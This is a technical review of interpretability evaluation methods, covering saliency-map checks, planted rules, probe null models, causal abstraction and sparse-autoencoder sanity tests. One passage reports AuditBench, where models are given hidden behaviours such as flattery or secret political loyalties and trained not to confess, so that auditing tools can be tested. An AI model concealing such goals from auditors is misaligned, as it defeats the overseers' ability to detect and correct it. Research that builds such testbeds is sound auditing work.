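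Grad-CAM followed these drops closely. So did TCAV, which uses example pictures chosen by the user to define a concept and measures how strongly that concept affects a class score. Guided backpropagation changed very little and still highlighted the dog's edges. Yang and Kim also adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it left the network's output almost unchanged. In over 80% of pictures, the methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient still gave the dog much more weight than the scenery it covered.

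### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

An auditor usually doesn't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a network that relies on a hospital's tag to detect arthritis in X-rays. They added a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class in sets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs.

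To check whether a network relied on the cue, they added the cue to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. They called a network spurious if it switched to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue. The table shows how similar the maps were for the tag on hand X-rays, measured by SSIM.

| Maps compared | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
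|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged pictures, with a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged pictures, with a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal networks on untagged pictures | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the spurious network relied on it, but they also highlighted it quite strongly for the normal network, which could cause a false alarm. On untagged pictures, guided backpropagation gave similar maps for both networks, so an engineer who saw only those pictures would have little reason to worry. The lower figures for the two gradient methods are harder to interpret, because noisy maps from two normal networks might differ just as much. An engineer with only one network couldn't make the comparison anyway. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking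 for it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without a warning about possible shortcuts, the median rating for a spurious network was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, TCAV or a list of influential training pictures. With a warning, only the TCAV group clearly rejected it, with a median of 2. The explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but none of them revealed an unsuspected shortcut. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a more optimistic view of the ability of some explanations to detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing different types of explanation.

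Someone who already suspects that the network relies on the tag can check without a map, by adding the tag to other pictures and seeing whether the network's answers change. The researchers classified their networks this way.

### Removing training examples

Researchers can also remove a cue from the training data. To test the claim that a network uses fingers to identify fish, they could delete every training photograph that contains fingers and retrain the network. They would then measure whether fingers still raise the fish score and whether the map still highlights them.

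- If both effects disappear, the map probably reflects something the network learned from those photographs.
- If the network stops reacting to fingers but the map still highlights them, the map describes the picture.
- If the network still reacts but the highlight is gone, the map is missing part of the decision process.
- If both effects remain, the network learned about fingers from other examples, and the deletion hasn't tested the map.

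Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, developed a systematic version. A datamodel predicts how a network would classify one chosen picture if it had trained on a given subset S′ of the training data. The quantity it predicts is the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. The prediction is a simple sum,

margin ≈ θ₀ + Σ θⱼ,

over all training examples j in S′. Removing a group of examples should lower the margin by the sum of their weights θⱼ.

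To find the weights, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. Training that many was feasible because each network took only 17 seconds. They recorded each network's margins and fitted the sums by linear regression, with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero. When they then removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 pictures and retrained, the predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.96. For about half of the 300 test pictures, removing 250 or fewer training pictures was enough to make the retrained network misclassify the picture.

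Other methods take less computation because they use far fewer trained networks. Influence functions, for example, estimate from a single network how the loss on a test picture would change if one training example counted slightly more. These methods are less accurate at finding the training pictures that a prediction depends on. Using datamodels, Ilyas and colleagues could get a fifth of the test pictures misclassified by removing about 40 training pictures for each, while the best of the other methods they tried needed over 600.

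A datamodel describes the average result of a training procedure, so it doesn't explain any single network.

### Same data, different seeds

Random choices during training, such as the starting weights, can lead networks to learn different rules. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compared networks that differed only in choices of this kind, including the random seed. In every application the paper examined, networks that were equally accurate on ordinary test data behaved differently in stress tests.

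In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or had neither property. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy. The researchers then tested them on strings such as "())(", which has two of each bracket but isn't properly nested. Some networks classified these strings by the count, others by the nesting, and a small group by the first bracket alone. For networks with two or three layers, whether they followed the counting or the nesting rule depended on the training settings and the seed.

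Suppose a method gives the explanation "it counts brackets" for all 270 networks. This is true of some of them, but the method doesn't distinguish those from the rest, so its correct answers shouldn't count in its favor. A researcher should look for inputs on which the networks disagree and check whether the explanations differ too. If the networks agree everywhere, they may share a rule, and identical explanations may be correct. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a way to train a set of models that fit the same data but behave differently on other inputs, so the comparison doesn't depend on random seeds happening to produce such models.

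Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in the string. In some networks, Li and colleagues did find heads that distinguished brackets that broke the nesting rule from those that didn't. These heads could be identified from ordinary strings, and their presence usually predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule on the unusual ones. But when the researchers disabled the heads, they found that some types had been making networks less likely to follow the rule. An explanation can therefore vary with the rule that networks follow, and even predict their behaviour, without describing how they carry out the rule.

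### Language models with a hidden rule

Recent studies plant rules in language models by fine-tuning, or further training, an existing model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2, a small model from Google, to answer yes or no according to a random decision tree. Each tree used one to four of the ten input fields. One rule might be to approve any red car with more than 200 horsepower. They trained a third of the models to explain their true rule, a third to explain a false one, and a third to give no explanation.

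Another language model then received ten of a model's answers, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and predicted that model's other answers. The table gives the accuracy of these predictions in percent.

| Extra information | No explanation trained | True explanation trained | False explanation trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
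| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching (gradient-based) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |

Only the gradient-based tools helped consistently. To find out why, Zhong and colleagues analyzed the scores each tool gave to the fields. About 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores was explained by whether the model's learned rule used the field, and 3% by which field it was. For the logit lens, which decodes a middle layer as if it were the last, the figures were 2% and 47%, so its scores depended more on which field was being scored than on whether the rule used it.

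The same design can test what a model reports about itself. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to give particular weights to different attributes when making choices, and the models then reported those weights with some accuracy. The original models' reports had almost no correlation with the new weights (0.10 and −0.01), so the fine-tuned models weren't just guessing from general knowledge.

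### From planted rules to natural ones

A method that succeeds on planted rules may not succeed on rules a network learns on its own. Yang and Kim accept that they can't guarantee it will, but argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. Zhong and colleagues similarly treat their results as a lower bound on how difficult real auditing is. This argument only supports conclusions from failures, and even a failure can come from the artificial setting. For example, the autoencoders in *Pando* came from a published collection made for the original Gemma 2, so their dictionaries may have had no entries for a rule that fine-tuning added later.

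Successes need more caution, because a tool can seem to uncover a planted rule when it has only detected what the fine-tuning data were about, which is an explanation of the data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' activations on the first few words of unrelated web text before and after fine-tuning. The average difference revealed the topic of the fine-tuning data, and adding it to a model's activations made the model write text similar to those data. An AI agent with this information was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the fine-tuning than agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of this trace of the topic, although in some cases the model then learned the planted behaviour less well.

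The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects which tools work. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, gave models 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, by training them either on documents that described the behaviour or on conversations that demonstrated it. They also trained the models not to confess. With the milder form of this training, tools that read or modify activations raised an AI auditor's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models trained on documents, but the rate stayed at about 34% on those trained on conversations.

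Zhou and colleagues recommend doing a "dry run" before explaining a real network, by training a similar network that must use a known cue and checking that the explanation method finds that cue. For language models, it would be sensible to plant the same rule in several ways, with ordinary text mixed in, and to trust a method only if it finds the rule each time.

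## Comparing probes with random networks and other null models

Planting a known rule requires training new networks, which few researchers can afford to do with a large language model. A cheaper option is to keep the existing network and run the same analysis on something that lacks the mechanism in question, such as the randomized copies in the weight test for saliency maps. Statisticians call such a stand-in a null model. Researchers have used null models most with probes, which are classifiers that predict properties from a network's activations.

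### What a perfect probe would measure

Suppose a probe receives the activations for "love is blind" and correctly labels "love" as a noun. Anyone who knows English could do the same from the sentence alone. If the activations still identify the sentence, a strong enough probe can work out the part of speech, even if the network itself never distinguishes nouns from verbs.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a proof. Let S be the sentence, R the network's activations for it, T the property, and I, as before, mutual information. Processing a sentence cannot add information about T, so I(T; R) is at most I(T; S). If no two sentences have exactly the same activations, someone could in principle reconstruct S from R, so I(T; R) is also at least I(T; S), and the two must be equal. This assumption is mild, because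 two sentences are extremely unlikely to produce exactly the same long list of real numbers.

A perfect probe would therefore measure how well the sentence determines the property, which is a fact about English. Networks differ only in how easily a probe can extract the property, and Pimentel and colleagues admitted that nobody had a good definition of "easily".

They also measured how much BERT adds to fastText, a method that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence. In English, a word's part of speech has 3.61 bits of uncertainty. A probe on fastText vectors left 0.39 bits unresolved and a probe on BERT left 0.23, so BERT's use of context removed another 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the 11 languages they tested. A word's part of speech depends mostly on the word itself, so probing for it is a poor test of what a network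 does with a sentence.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do by memorising words. They gave every distinct word a random label from the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They called this a control task, and defined

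selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The table shows their results, in percent, for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a large hidden layer improved accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by over 20 points on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang therefore recommended choosing probes that are both accurate and selective.

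Pimentel and colleagues objected that this penalises memorisation, although knowing a language includes having memorised its words. The control task also removes all ambiguity, since "love" gets the same random tag in every sentence, so a lookup table can solve it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) had a related problem. Its own type of probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other comparison had suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to describe the labels given the activations. This description is longer when the probe has to memorise, so the measure reflects how hard the labels are to extract as well as how well the probe predicts them.

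Researchers still use control tasks, and now adapt them to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when researchers copy it into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, all 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B.

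### Untrained networks

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity to mean that the activations "genuinely" encode the property, but this doesn't imply that the network learned to encode it. Hewitt and Liang also passed ELMo's trained word vectors through layers with random weights. A linear probe on the output still reached 96.3% accuracy on the real tags, with a selectivity of 20.6. A probe on ELMo's second trained layer reached only 96.6%, though its selectivity was higher, at 31.4.

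A task that depends more on context shows a clearer difference between trained and untrained networks. When the probe had to find the word that each word grammatically depends on, it reached 79.9% with the untrained layers and 89.7% with ELMo's first trained layer. Giving the probe less training data can also make the difference clearer. Hewitt and Liang cite a 2018 study by Zhang and Bowman in which trained and untrained networks were almost equal on parts of speech until the researchers cut the number of training examples for the probe.

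### Decodable but not used

A probe may decode a property that the network learned to encode but doesn't use for its task. In 2021, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy found that probes could decode properties that were useless for the network's task. To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers have to change the network's activations and see what happens to its output.

Amnesic probing, which Elazar, Ravfogel, Jacovi and Goldberg introduced the same year, does this by erasing the property. Researchers train a linear classifier to predict the property from an activation h. If w is the direction the classifier relies on, with length 1, they replace h with

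h − (w·h)w,

which removes everything along that direction. They then train another classifier on what is left, remove its direction too, and continue until no linear classifier does better than guessing. Finally they let the network carry on from the altered activations. If its predictions stay the same, it probably wasn't using the property in that form. Any removal does some damage, so they need to compare the result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

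*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a removal test of this kind on Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. A plane in the model's activations cleanly separated sums with a carried one, such as 27 + 64, from sums without one, such as 18 + 11. Removing this plane lowered accuracy to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.1% on average. A probe could have read the carry from this plane even though the model hardly needed the plane to add.

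A removal test can miss a property that the network uses if there is a backup. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network copies an input bit X to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. Setting just one neuron to 0 never changes the output, because the other still carries the bit. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 does change the output, so a researcher who only tried removal would miss A's influence. Removal can also make it look as if the network uses a property when it doesn't. If singular subjects in the data are mostly men, erasing gender will also erase some information about grammatical number, and the network may then make mistakes in verb agreement even though it never used gender.

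### Maps of the world in word vectors

In 2024, Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-2, a language model from Meta, as it processed the names of places. The probes predicted the places' latitude and longitude quite accurately, and Gurnee and Tegmark described such representations as "the basic ingredients of a world model".

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, had already found limited geographic information in earlier language models and suggested that models could infer it from which words occur together. Texts about Lyon and Marseille share French words and mentions of French food and politicians, so a model that tracks word use will give the two cities similar activations without having anything like a map. Gurnee and Tegmark objected that the study covered only a few hundred cities and small models.

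Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this explanation on Gurnee and Tegmark's list of 39,585 places. Barenholtz replaced the activations with static word vectors and averaged the vectors of the words in each place's name. Static vectors are computed once, from the words that tend to occur near each word. Barenholtz also used static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, so Paris in France and Paris in Texas had different vectors. The table gives results for 5,984 places that were not used to train the probes. R² is the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions account for.

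| What the probe received | R², latitude | R², longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static word vectors (GloVe), averaged | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Static vectors of Wikipedia articles | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Activations of Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Activations of Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km |

Word vectors alone thus account for about half of the variation. Barenholtz looked at which words had vectors most similar to those of the place names. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", western ones to American universities such as "purdue", and southern ones to "dengue". A probe can combine many of these similarities into a fairly good guess at a place's coordinates, even though none of the words specifies a coordinate.

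R² also makes all these methods look better than they are, because most of the variation in the coordinates is between countries. Predicting that every place is at the average position for its country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude. Within countries, the correlation between the Llama-2 probe's latitudes and the true ones was only about 0.36. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training data, every method did worse on that continent than guessing the average position would have. That counts against a single global coordinate system, though a probe with thousands of inputs may also learn to rely on continent-specific clues even when a more general direction exists.

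Llama-2 still does better than the word vectors, even at locating places within a country. Barenholtz removed from its activations everything that a linear function could predict from the country, and then everything that one could predict from the word vectors. A new probe on the remainder still ordered places within their countries, with a correlation of 0.46 for latitude. This could come from richer word associations than the static vectors contain, or from something more like a map. The Wikipedia vectors also have an unfair advantage, since a language model must work out from the name alone which place it refers to. Barenholtz therefore leaves open whether language models have world models, and argues only that decoding accuracy isn't enough to show that they do. The largest model in the comparison was Llama-2-7B, so the result may not hold for today's far larger models.

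The same comparison matters for claims about emotions. A recent study identified emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations on stories whose writer was forbidden to name the emotion. Such stories can still contain related words, such as "funeral" and "tears" in a story about grief. Barenholtz used similar stories about 12 emotions and found that averaged word vectors picked the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for uniform guessing.

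### The dead salmon and the random BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a general test for such cases. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the fish's brain that seemed to respond, because it tested thousands of spots and the researchers deliberately didn't correct for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, a thousand tests on pure noise will produce about 50 false positives.

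The paper repeats the exercise with a BERT whose weights are all random. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, many components of the activations correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests would remove these correlations. A probe also predicted the tone better than chance, but for a different reason. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so the average over a sentence depends on which words are in it. The probe can learn that the random vector for "awful" goes with bad reviews. It has then learned something true about reviews, while BERT has only provided a way of telling words apart.

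The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- The estimate is unreliable, for example because it changes with the random seed or because nobody corrected for multiple tests.
- Even the best explanation of the permitted type fits the network badly, as when researchers look for a straight direction and the network stores the property in some other form.
- Several incompatible explanations fit equally well. In the network with two copies of X, "the bit travels through A" and "the bit travels through B" both reproduce every output.
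- The researchers measured one thing and claimed another, for instance by reporting that a probe can decode a property as evidence that the network computes it.

Null models help mainly with the last of these, and sometimes with the first. To decide between explanations that make the same predictions, researchers need new interventions, such as setting A to 1 when X is 0, because more careful statistics cannot separate them.

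The proposed test works as follows. Researchers train a probe on the real network and record its accuracy. They then make B copies of the network with different random weights, train a new probe on each, and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

Suppose the probe scores 85% on the trained network and lower on all 99 random networks. Then p = (1 + 0)/(99 + 1) = 1/100. If it had scored at least 85% on four of them, p would be 5/100. Twenty random networks are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05 if the probe scores lower on all of them, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

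The paper ran three such tests with 100 random networks each. On film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer was distinguishable from the random networks. On parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from them. The third test used Gurnee and Tegmark's places and Pythia-160m, a small language model. Its random networks kept the trained word vectors and randomized only the layers after them. A probe on the word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 by the end of the random layers. In the trained network it rose slightly, so the final layers were statistically far above the random ones. The later layers had therefore learned something relevant to geography, but most of what the probe could read was already in the word vectors.

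The non-significant result on the film reviews shows only that this probe, using averaged activations, was not good evidence that BERT has learned something about tone. BERT may still have done so.

### Choosing the null model

A fully random network is a weak baseline. A probe would recover geography better from a network that had learned only which words occur together, so a small p-value would not distinguish that network from one with an internal map. Researchers should choose a null model that lacks only the property they want to claim. The table lists options from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Hewitt and Liang, and Barenholtz.

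| Null model | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Does the result depend on training at all? |
| Trained word vectors, random later layers | Do the later layers add anything to the word vectors? |
| One block of layers random | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Partly trained network | Was the result already there before the network could do the task? |
| Activations rotated at random | Does the result depend on individual neurons? |
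| Shuffled labels | Could the probe have scored this well by overfitting? |
| One random label per word | How much can the probe do by memorising words? |
| Static word vectors | Are word associations enough? |
| Random directions removed | Would any removal of this size have the same effect? |

Some null models are uninformative for some methods. A linear probe can undo a rotation, so it will do as well on rotated activations as on the originals, and comparing the two doesn't test whether the network learned the property. Rotation is useful for testing a claim that one particular neuron represents something.

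The size of the difference between trained and random networks matters as well as its p-value, because with enough random networks, a difference of one percentage point can be statistically significant. Support for the claim that a network has learned a property depends on how far its score exceeds that of the best null model, rather than how far it exceeds guessing.

### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

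Causal abstraction is a more demanding method than probing, because it tests a proposed algorithm by intervening on the network. For example, the text "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm would first determine whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and then output the other name. To test whether a network works this way, researchers look for a part of its activations that corresponds to the result of the first step. They copy this part from a run on one sentence into a run on another, and check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's under the same change. The share of cases in which it matches is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

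The intermediate step is rarely stored in a single neuron, so researchers train an alignment map, which translates the activations into new coordinates, one or more of which should correspond to the step. The map is usually just a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried much more flexible maps, which were themselves neural networks. On sentences like the one about the mango, these maps reached 100% accuracy with language models whose weights were random. The maps also worked on small trained models that could not do the task.

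This happens for the same reason that Pimentel and colleagues identified for probes, which is that even a random network's activations still identify the sentence. A flexible map can therefore carry out the algorithm itself, by computing who the giver is and then producing whatever activations make the network output the desired name.

Sutter and colleagues also proved that, if the maps are unrestricted, any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves the same task. The proof applies to networks that are large enough, keep different inputs distinct at every layer, and can produce every output from every layer. It doesn't cover random networks, because they don't solve the task, so the evidence about random networks is experimental.

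Restricting the maps makes the method somewhat more informative. In the same study, linear maps came close to a perfect fit only on the fully trained model, and during training their accuracy roughly followed the model's own ability. The flexible maps also failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses this kind of failure to argue that a contrived map is of little help in predicting what a network will do in new cases, which is what people want from an explanation. The paper still accepts that, in a minimal sense, every such network implements every such algorithm. If a model has learned to check whether a price lies between two numbers, for example, the explanation should still hold when the prices are in Turkish lira. The paper cites evidence that algorithms found with linear maps help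 to predict such cases, though it says the right restriction probably varies between systems and tasks.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues showed that linear maps can also make a model appear to follow an algorithm it doesn't use. They tested the language model Pythia-1b for a deliberately absurd algorithm that uses a singular verb when the subject is a man and a plural verb when it is a woman, as in "The woman next to the counter are". The model doesn't write like this. But it has one direction in its activations that separates men from women and another that shifts the verb between "is" and "are". A linear map can link the two, so that copying "woman" from one sentence into another pushes the verb towards the plural. This took maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

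The plane they removed from Llama 3.1 8B came from the same kind of search. Its intervention accuracy suggested that the model stores the carried one there, which is a plausible step in addition, but two further checks suggested otherwise. The model still added almost as well after they removed the plane. Within the plane, the direction that separated the sums was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. For subject-verb agreement, which the model does use, the two directions could line up.

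A nonsensical algorithm would also make a good null model. Researchers who think they have found an algorithm in a network could run the same search for a nonsensical one of the same form, using the same type of map. If the nonsensical algorithm fits about as well, the original algorithm's good fit is not evidence that the network uses it.

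## Testing dictionary features against the text they were trained on

Probes and alignment maps look for something that a researcher named in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead produces thousands of features from a large collection of text, and a language model names them afterwards. The text therefore affects which features exist, what names they get and how well the names score, and any of these effects can be mistaken for a discovery about the network.

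### Making, naming and scoring features

To train an SAE, researchers run text through the network and record the activation x at one layer for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The SAE turns x into a list z with one number per dictionary entry, then tries to rebuild x from that list:

z = σ(Ax + a)

x̂ = Dz + d.

The SAE learns A, a, D and d, while σ sets negative values to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and zⱼ is how active feature j is. Training lowers the average, over all tokens, of

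|x − x̂|² + λ Σ zⱼ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, which keeps most entries at zero. TopK, a newer type of SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z. The Gemma 2 2B dictionaries in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) are typical in size. They had 73,728 entries for activations of 2,304 numbers, and about 160 entries were active at a time in the main comparison. Training used 500 million tokens of web text.

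The loss is an average over tokens, so common patterns affect it more. If an entry removes an error e whenever a pattern occurs, and the pattern occurs in a fraction p of the tokens, the entry lowers the loss by about pe. For the same e, an entry for a pattern found in one token per thousand lowers the loss a thousand times as much as an entry for a pattern found in one token per million.

Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions, some much more frequent than others. Four types of SAE each accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions and TopK recovered 43%, nearly always the most frequent ones. When all directions were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them and the other three types found almost none, so uneven frequency wasn't the only problem.

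To name a feature, a program collects the passages that activate it most strongly (up to 15 in this study) and asks a language model what they have in common. A second model then gets the name and 100 new passages, 50 that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't, and predicts which are which. Its accuracy is the feature's score. Researchers call this test detection. In another test, fuzzing, the program marks words in each passage, sometimes the ones that activated the feature and sometimes others, and the model judges whether the marks are correct. In simulation, the oldest and most compute-intensive test, the model predicts how active the feature is on each word.

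A wrong name can still score well. Suppose a feature responds only to the phrase "economic development", but its name is "business and economic growth". All 50 activating passages fit the name. If four of the random passages are about business, the judge makes four mistakes and the score is 0.96. Random passages rarely include text that fits a broad name but not a narrower one, so the test seldom shows which name is right.

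### The BERT neuron illusion

Like the BERT neuron that seemed to detect song titles on Quora and dated events on Wikipedia, other neurons appeared to detect different things in different text. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four collections of text. They had pairs of people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both people found one in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, but also in 82% of the sets that lay furthest along a random direction in BERT's activations. For sets of random sentences, the figure was 14%.

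They traced the illusion to three causes. First, the four collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a direction come from a different place in each collection. Second, sentences with similar content have similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours and to share a topic. Similarly, the ten northernmost houses in a country are probably in one village and may share a postcode, but going north doesn't generally bring anyone closer to that postcode. Third, some people see patterns very readily, and one annotator reported 40 patterns in 25 sets while another reported 23 in 40.

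Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron and counted the words in each group. Within a single collection of sentences, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups for about a quarter of word-neuron pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. The pattern held in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, so most of the apparent meanings depended on the collection, but 1.9% is still far above what chance would produce in four collections at once.

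SAE features also depend on the text used to train them. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that the features of an optimal dictionary must satisfy. For instance, no feature should be active only when another one is. Real SAEs met these conditions on their training text but increasingly violated them as the test text became less similar to it.

### Dictionaries of random networks

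Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the random-network control to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained separate SAEs on five versions of each model.

| Version | What is random | Name scores | Spread over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | High | Rises in later layers |
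| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training began | Often close to trained | Low |
| Re-randomized | All weights, with the mean and variance of the trained ones | Often close to trained | Low |
| Re-randomized except word vectors | All weights between the first and last layers | Often close to trained | Low |
| Noise control | The vector for each token, drawn afresh every time the token occurs | About chance | High everywhere |

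The SAEs were of the TopK type with k = 32, had 64 times as many entries as the activations had dimensions, and were trained on 100 million tokens of web text. Llama 3.1 70B named 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE and judged the names, mostly by fuzzing. For Pythia 6.9B, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random networks about as well as those of trained networks. Heap and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a billion tokens and got similar results.

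The features show how a random network can score so well. In an untrained Pythia 6.9B, one feature responded to the word "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and Asics shoes. In a re-randomized one, a feature responded to "Stark" in Starkville, in a company called Stark Raving Solutions and in Tony Stark. The language model used to name the features called this one "nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". The network had only kept one token distinct from the others, and the idea of authority came from the language model that wrote the name.

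Heap and colleagues looked for a number that would expose such features, and used token entropy. Let p(t) be the share of a feature's total activation, over its strongest passages, that falls on token t. Then

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t).

A feature that responds only to "Stark" has H = 0. One that responds equally to eight different tokens has H = log 8, or about 2.1 with natural logarithms. Average H rose with depth in the trained networks and stayed low in the random ones, so this measure does separate them.

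High entropy alone is weak evidence that a network learned a feature, since the noise control also had high entropy in every layer. Tokens in that control have no fixed vectors, so no feature can be specific to one token. Entropy is more useful when combined with the name score. In random networks, features that responded to more tokens had less accurate names. Only the trained networks had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate names, and these are the best candidates for something the network learned. A trained network may also have, and use, a feature for a single word.

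### Why random networks give readable features

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that text already has the structure an SAE looks for, because any given word or topic is absent most of the time. Suppose the input vectors are x = Dz + noise, where z is a list with few non-zero entries. A layer with random weights W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z + W · noise.

The directions have changed but the list z is the same, so an SAE could recover it from the output as well as from the input.

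The other explanation is that random layers create or strengthen this structure. When the researchers passed word vectors through a random two-layer network, SAEs needed less activity to reconstruct the outputs than to reconstruct the original vectors. Even outputs computed from Gaussian noise were almost as easy to reconstruct sparsely as outputs computed from structured data.

They leave open which effect is larger. The second effect could explain good reconstruction, but probably not good names, because a name can only succeed if the feature is tied to something in the text.

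Two earlier studies had found that trained networks did clearly better than random ones. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues reported that name scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. The first result fits the low scores that Heap and colleagues got for small random models. On the second, they point out that language and chess differ. A rare word such as "serendipitous" can be understood on its own, whereas a knight fork need not be rare and depends on where several pieces stand, so a network has to work it out, which a random one presumably can't do.

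### Random dictionaries on a trained network

Korznikov and colleagues randomized the other half of the experiment. They kept the trained language model and froze parts of the SAE at random values:

- With a frozen decoder, the feature directions in D are random and fixed, and the SAE learns only when to activate them.
- With a frozen encoder, A is random and fixed, so the SAE can't learn which texts activate a feature, apart from adjusting thresholds.
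- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

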